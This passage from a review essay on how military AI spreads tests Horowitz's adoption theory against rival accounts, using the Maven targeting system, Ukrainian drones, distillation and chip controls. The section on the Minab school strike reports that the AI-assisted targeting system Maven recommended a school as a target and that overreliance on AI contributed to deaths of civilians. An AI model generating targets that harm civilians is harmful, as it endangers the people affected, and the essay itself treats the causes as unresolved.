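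To test this, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and it relied on foreign suppliers for essential equipment. Its military tried hard to compensate by training scientists, sponsoring research and subsidizing manufacturers. It produced excellent electric mines, and in 1904 it became the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But it could not electrify broadly. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse code machines. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

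Russia's general poverty or a conservative military culture might explain its failure with electricity equally well. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with these. It had 18 before the war and launched the first submarine designed to lay mines. In 1916–17, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines there. Ding and Dafoe argue that since Russia could master a difficult new weapon, its failure with electricity probably came from its weak electrical industry.

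The comparison is ingenious, but it doesn't fully control for organization. The disaster at Tannenberg happened to the Russian army, while the submarines belonged to the navy, which may have been better at adopting technology. Ding and Dafoe have a partial reply, since the Russian navy also suffered from its dependence on German wireless equipment in the war with Japan. But a few submarine crews are also easier to train than a whole army's signalers, whatever the state of civilian industry. The case shows that a weak industrial base can hold a military back, but not how much a strong base helps an organization that resists change.

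Their forecast for AI is less secure. They count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that the largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That assumes AI will take as long as electricity did, but they also cite evidence that the delays have been getting shorter. Armies also had to manufacture and install every radio and generator, whereas they can load new software onto equipment they already own. Retraining people may still take years.

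### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who had challenged Horowitz on suicide bombing, raise a different doubt about rapid diffusion in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018). They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made it much harder for a rising state to save time and money by copying the leader's weapons, which many scholars had assumed it could do. Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite globalization and cyber espionage.

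A modern fighter has to work as a whole, and small faults can be fatal. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of a jet engine with a 0.1 percent chance of failure, which is unacceptable in an aircraft with only one engine. Stolen blueprints may not help enough. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Much of the necessary knowledge is in the experience of engineers and technicians.

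The argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy applies only partly to AI. Someone who steals a trained algorithm has exactly what its owner has, unlike someone who copies a jet engine. But the thief still has to connect the algorithm to sensors, weapons and communications, and make it work against an enemy trying to deceive it. So the argument is strong for an autonomous fighter aircraft but weak for a program that labels images on an ordinary computer.

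### What remains in dispute

Gilli and Gilli's argument is largely compatible with the 2018 article. Horowitz also says that complexity and the difficulty of integrating systems could slow the spread of specialized military AI. Their evidence makes this slower spread more likely for advanced weapons but does little to change his expectations about simpler uses.

Ding and Dafoe are also closer to Horowitz's view than their criticism suggests. They quote his prediction that commercial AI could narrow the gap between militaries but acknowledge that he also expected computing costs to favor rich countries. An earlier version of their paper describes a narrowing gap as only one of his scenarios. Horowitz also considered the economy, writing in the 2018 article that no country can keep its military superiority for long without the economic strength to support it, and that commercial competition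 in AI is largely about whose companies will lead new industries.

Horowitz still disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about the commercial scenario. He argues that civilian development allows military AI to spread and shortens the leader's advantage. They argue that it makes the advantage last, because a country can download an algorithm much more easily than it can acquire thousands of engineers who know how to adapt it. Part of the dispute is about what counts as adoption. An army that buys one generator has electricity in a sense, but it has not electrified. Horowitz should accept that point, since he distinguishes technologies from military innovations, and in 2020 he said that even easily copied AI could benefit some militaries more than others.

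Horowitz attributes those differences mainly to organization, while Ding and Dafoe emphasize industry. The United States is the hardest case to settle because it has both a leading AI industry and the established military that, on Horowitz's theory, has the most to lose from disruption. Horowitz warns that it could repeat the Royal Navy's experience with the aircraft carrier. Ding and Dafoe's theory suggests that its engineers and companies could keep it ahead, provided the armed forces can draw on them. A country with a flexible military and a weak AI industry would be a better test. If it gained a lasting advantage across many uses of AI, that would be strong evidence against Ding and Dafoe's theory. Success with a single weapon would be weaker evidence, since Russia managed that with submarines.

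## What wars and military adoption have shown (2022–2026)

When Horowitz's review appeared, AI had almost no record in war. Since then Russia and Ukraine have fought each other with millions of drones, and the United States has used AI to help select targets in a large air campaign. We can now compare parts of his argument with events.

### Where the US military has been slow

Adoption-capacity theory implies that an established military will adopt AI quickly where it helps people do their present jobs, and slowly where it threatens careers or requires new ways of fighting. The theory would be in doubt if disruptive uses spread just as fast, or if a lack of money and working technology alone explained the delays. Horowitz told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that his greatest worry was that American companies would lead in AI while their government lagged in adopting it. China might get the technology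 later but adopt it faster.

Jake Steckler, a former army aviation officer, provides the most detailed evidence on the American half of that worry in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He starts from Horowitz's theory and Ding's work on diffusion, and draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defense industry and universities. His case study is autonomous drones. He finds eight kinds of barrier and considers which would survive a major war.

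| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the sensors and computers that reliable autonomy needs | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as aids to helicopters | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Separate offices managed one drone's airframe and its munition | Much faster procedures |
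| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring an old drone | Most opposition disappears |
| Industry | American drone makers rely on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but some components take years to replace |
| Testing | An unmanned navy helicopter first flew in 2013 and won clearance in 2019 | Faster tests, and a preference for simpler systems |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis | Still slow, because doctrine and training take time |
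| Human oversight | Commanders have to approve the use of force | Some steps speed up, but people still approve |

Steckler's strongest example comes from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006, an army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander says the success rate rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. When the army returned to the idea in 2014, it gave Apache units an aging drone called the Shadow to provide extra surveillance for the pilots. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the Apache could handle. Units began deploying without it, yet the army kept the program until 2025 and honored Steckler's squadron partly for persisting with it.

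The Royal Navy made a similar choice when it used carriers to spot targets for battleships. In 2016 the general in charge of the army's aviation center argued against buying more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." But the Shadow was also poorly suited to the job, so the failure had both technical and organizational causes.

The shortfall in Replicator, a Pentagon program to buy cheap autonomous systems, also had mixed causes. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were a model that costs about $100,000, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procedure, saying that the armed services insisted on their existing contracts and that a committee of officers chose the aircraft. Steckler also blames weak manufacturing.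 One drone maker says that building in the United States costs 100 times as much because of limits on Chinese components. The manufacturing explanation is closer to Ding and Dafoe's argument, which emphasizes industry, than to Horowitz's.

Steckler's study is better at explaining how the barriers work than at measuring them. He started from Horowitz's theory and chose one of the hardest uses of AI. He also did not examine China's military in the same way, so we can't tell from his study whether China adopts faster. Ukraine offers a partial comparison. Its senior leaders at first dismissed cheap drones as low-tech, but accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground. Ukraine also cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. This fits Horowitz's idea that shocks make militaries drop old habits, but it also means a peacetime measure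 of organizational capital could badly underestimate how fast a threatened military will change.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found another weakness. Its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines the Pentagon's responsible-AI program, which aims to speed up AI adoption by making AI trustworthy. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing the GAO report, adds that the program's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Pentagon restructured its AI office.

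Andrew Mapes, a senior official in that office, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the restructuring lets it move faster. Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon is getting better at deploying AI while neglecting its ability to check the technology. Because the empty posts may reflect low priority rather than an inability to hire, they are weaker evidence for Horowitz than they seem.

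### Where adoption has been fast

Project Maven has grown from software that labels drone video into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that helps commanders find and rank targets. The United States used it in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Citing press reports, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that American commanders used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

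An intelligence official whom Steckler cites says that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed, not how many of the targets were correct or worth hitting. Steckler argues that the faster strikes brought neither strategic success nor a change in how the United States fights. If he is right, Maven is still not a military innovation in Horowitz's sense.

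Office use has spread even faster. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the number of personnel using its generative AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. He gives the example of a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. The number of reports Congress requires rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in Fortune (2026).

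Horowitz's theory did well here. It is narrower than the claim that large, old militaries are slow at everything, which this evidence would count against. Horowitz named Maven as an easy case in 2018, eight years before the Iran war, so this judgment was not made in hindsight. Maven still took nine years to get from its launch to that war, which is fast for the Pentagon but slow by other standards.

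The divide between easy and hard uses of AI persists in military intelligence. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, an army intelligence adviser, says that automatic target recognition has proved useful but that automated analysis "doesn't exist today." An outsider can't easily tell whether he is describing a limit of the technology or defending work that analysts regard as their own.

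Orders from senior leaders have so far given the military access to AI more readily than they have changed how it operates. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also set a July deadline for demonstrating priority AI projects, and Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed it.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that at least 123 of the dead were children and that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. It also reported that Maven had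 recommended the school site as a target. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary of that investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role by naming no other cause.

The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed this. It opened an investigation in March, but The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had delayed the part dealing with intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by October 23, according to EconoTimes.

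So nobody outside the investigation can say whether Maven singled out the building or passed on an old entry from a target list, or how carefully anyone checked its recommendation. Claude's role is also unknown, because although commanders reportedly used it through Maven in the first 24 hours of the war, when the missiles hit the school, that does not show that it was used for this target. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but a person who approves a recommendation without time to examine it provides little protection.

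If Bloomberg's account is right, the strike supports Horowitz's emphasis on organizations, because old data and missing staff made the software more dangerous. If Maven instead had good data and still mistook a school for a military site, that would suggest the technology was at fault. Analysts working by hand from the same outdated records might also have chosen the same target. In that case, AI's effect depends on whether a slower process would have caught the error.

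Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argue that systems like Maven are not autonomous weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, they distinguish the decision to start an operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a particular weapon, and they place Maven in the second stage. They also argue that autonomy in weapons is a matter of degree. In the 1980s, the American Patriot missile system could detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person, so lawmakers learn more by asking how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets than by asking whether it is autonomous.

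Their distinction makes the law clearer, and they use it to criticize a Senate draft defense bill that has dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and AI. But a recommendation made at the middle stage can determine who dies even when a person fires an ordinary missile, and rules that cover only weapons would not address that problem.

### Cheap drones and "precise mass"

Horowitz's commercial scenario predicts that military AI will spread quickly. The war in Ukraine is consistent with this prediction for drones, since accurate ones have spread beyond a few rich states.

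Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons fielded in large numbers. In the past, a military could have a few accurate weapons or many inaccurate ones. Cheaper manufacturing, widely available guidance technology and AI now let almost anyone have many accurate ones. He expects this to apply on land, at sea and in space as well as in the air.

The most important use of AI in these drones is the modest task of steering them the rest of the way to a target if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot still picks the target through the drone's camera. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk in the same interview that average pilots hit their targets 15 to 20 percent of the time and elite ones up to 75 percent. With AI guidance the rate is above 80 percent, after perhaps half an hour of training. Steckler cites a similar rise, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent,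 and says that one Ukrainian company sells the guidance module for $300. He adds that the strikes are still not very precise, so a hit may leave the target working.

Stronger states now also copy weapons from weaker ones. The American LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed. A company with perhaps fifteen employees won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025, and the drone flew in combat less than a year later. This is strong evidence for the commercial scenario. It also shows that the Pentagon can adopt a disruptive kind of weapon quickly when a small contract lets it avoid the usual procedures. Scharre (2026) concludes that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

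Drones that choose their own targets are still rare. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack by ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, and another in July 2026 that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people still outperform autonomous drones. The rapid spread of cheap drones depends on China, whose companies hold more than 80 percent of the world market for commercial drones. Neither Ukraine nor the United States has managed to do without Chinese parts.

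### Copying models and restricting chips

The most capable AI models cost far more to develop than a drone, so they are a harder test for the commercial scenario. They still spread, partly through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers of a better one, without needing any other access to it. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team built on Llama. But Elbaum also cites a popular ranking in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

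The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese and trail the leading American ones by some months. Horowitz's commercial scenario predicts a lead this short. Even the US military gets its most advanced models from companies, and in May 2026 it raised the number of approved suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release. That would move the United States some way toward Horowitz's other scenario, in which a few great powers keep the lead.

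Ding and Dafoe could accept all of this and still expect the American lead to last, because chatbot rankings don't measure how many engineers a country has to adapt the models. It would count against their view if a country with a weak AI industry turned open models into broad military strength, but none has clearly done so yet.

However, Horowitz wrote in 2018 that scarce computing power would slow the spread of AI, and governments can create that scarcity through chip controls. The United States began banning exports of high-end chips in 2022, and by June 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to limit rivals' ability to make their own. Elbaum points out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed despite the controls. He argues that distillation weakens the controls because an imitator needs far less data and computing power than the original developer.

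Chinese developers might have caught up faster without the controls, so the narrower gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that the controls failed. If the gap widens over the next year or two, that will support the scenario in which a few countries pull ahead. If it stays at a few months, distillation and more efficient training will have made up for the missing chips.

### General AI and the possibility of a lasting lead

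Horowitz expected narrow AI to matter most for armed forces until the late 2030s. That forecast already looks wrong for analysis, planning and office work, since Claude and similar models can do many kinds of task. It looks more accurate for weapons. Horowitz and Kahn say that software running on a weapon should have a narrow, well-defined job, and that it is unclear what a large language model would add. Steckler finds that models capable of reasoning are too slow for small drones in battle.

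Some technology executives expect a much more abrupt change. They compare artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to the Manhattan Project, after which only one country had the atomic bomb. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that anyone looking for "the AI nuclear weapon" is missing the point, because AI is a general-purpose technology. He doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment, and he thinks a laboratory breakthrough is very different from government adoption. He also thinks a state is unlikely to attack a rival to stop it from reaching AGI first, because the attacker would have to be almost certain that coming second was worthless and would have to know what to hit and when.

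His reply is persuasive against the idea of a finish line, but less so against the possibility that a lead grows. If AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, the company with the best model will also improve fastest, and a six-month gap could come to mean a much larger difference in ability. Distillation would not necessarily close the gap, because rivals can imitate only the models they can use. If a company or government kept its strongest system private, rivals would be copying an older one. The narrow gap between public models is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the leaders stopped releasing their best ones. Horowitz partly allows for this, since he says it is unclear whether military returns rise in proportion to how advanced the AI is.

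The other challenge is to Horowitz's central claim about organizations. Adoption is slow largely because people must write doctrine, plan training, test software and make systems communicate with each other. AI could do a large part of this work, as it already does with reports to Congress. But the army kept the Shadow for a decade because its officers had little reason to report bad news and its leaders did not want to give up helicopters, not because it lacked staff time. Better software could have shown them that the program was failing, but the units that left their drones behind already knew this.

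A government might get around such people by building a new organization. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Bot Mutiny. A command with no crewed aircraft to protect should find autonomy easier to accept, but it will have to compete for money with services that have them. If AI eventually lets a small staff run forces that now need hundreds of thousands of people, far fewer people would have to change how they work. General AI would then be expensive to develop but require little reorganization, like nuclear weapons in Horowitz's scheme. His theory would predict that the richest states pull further ahead.
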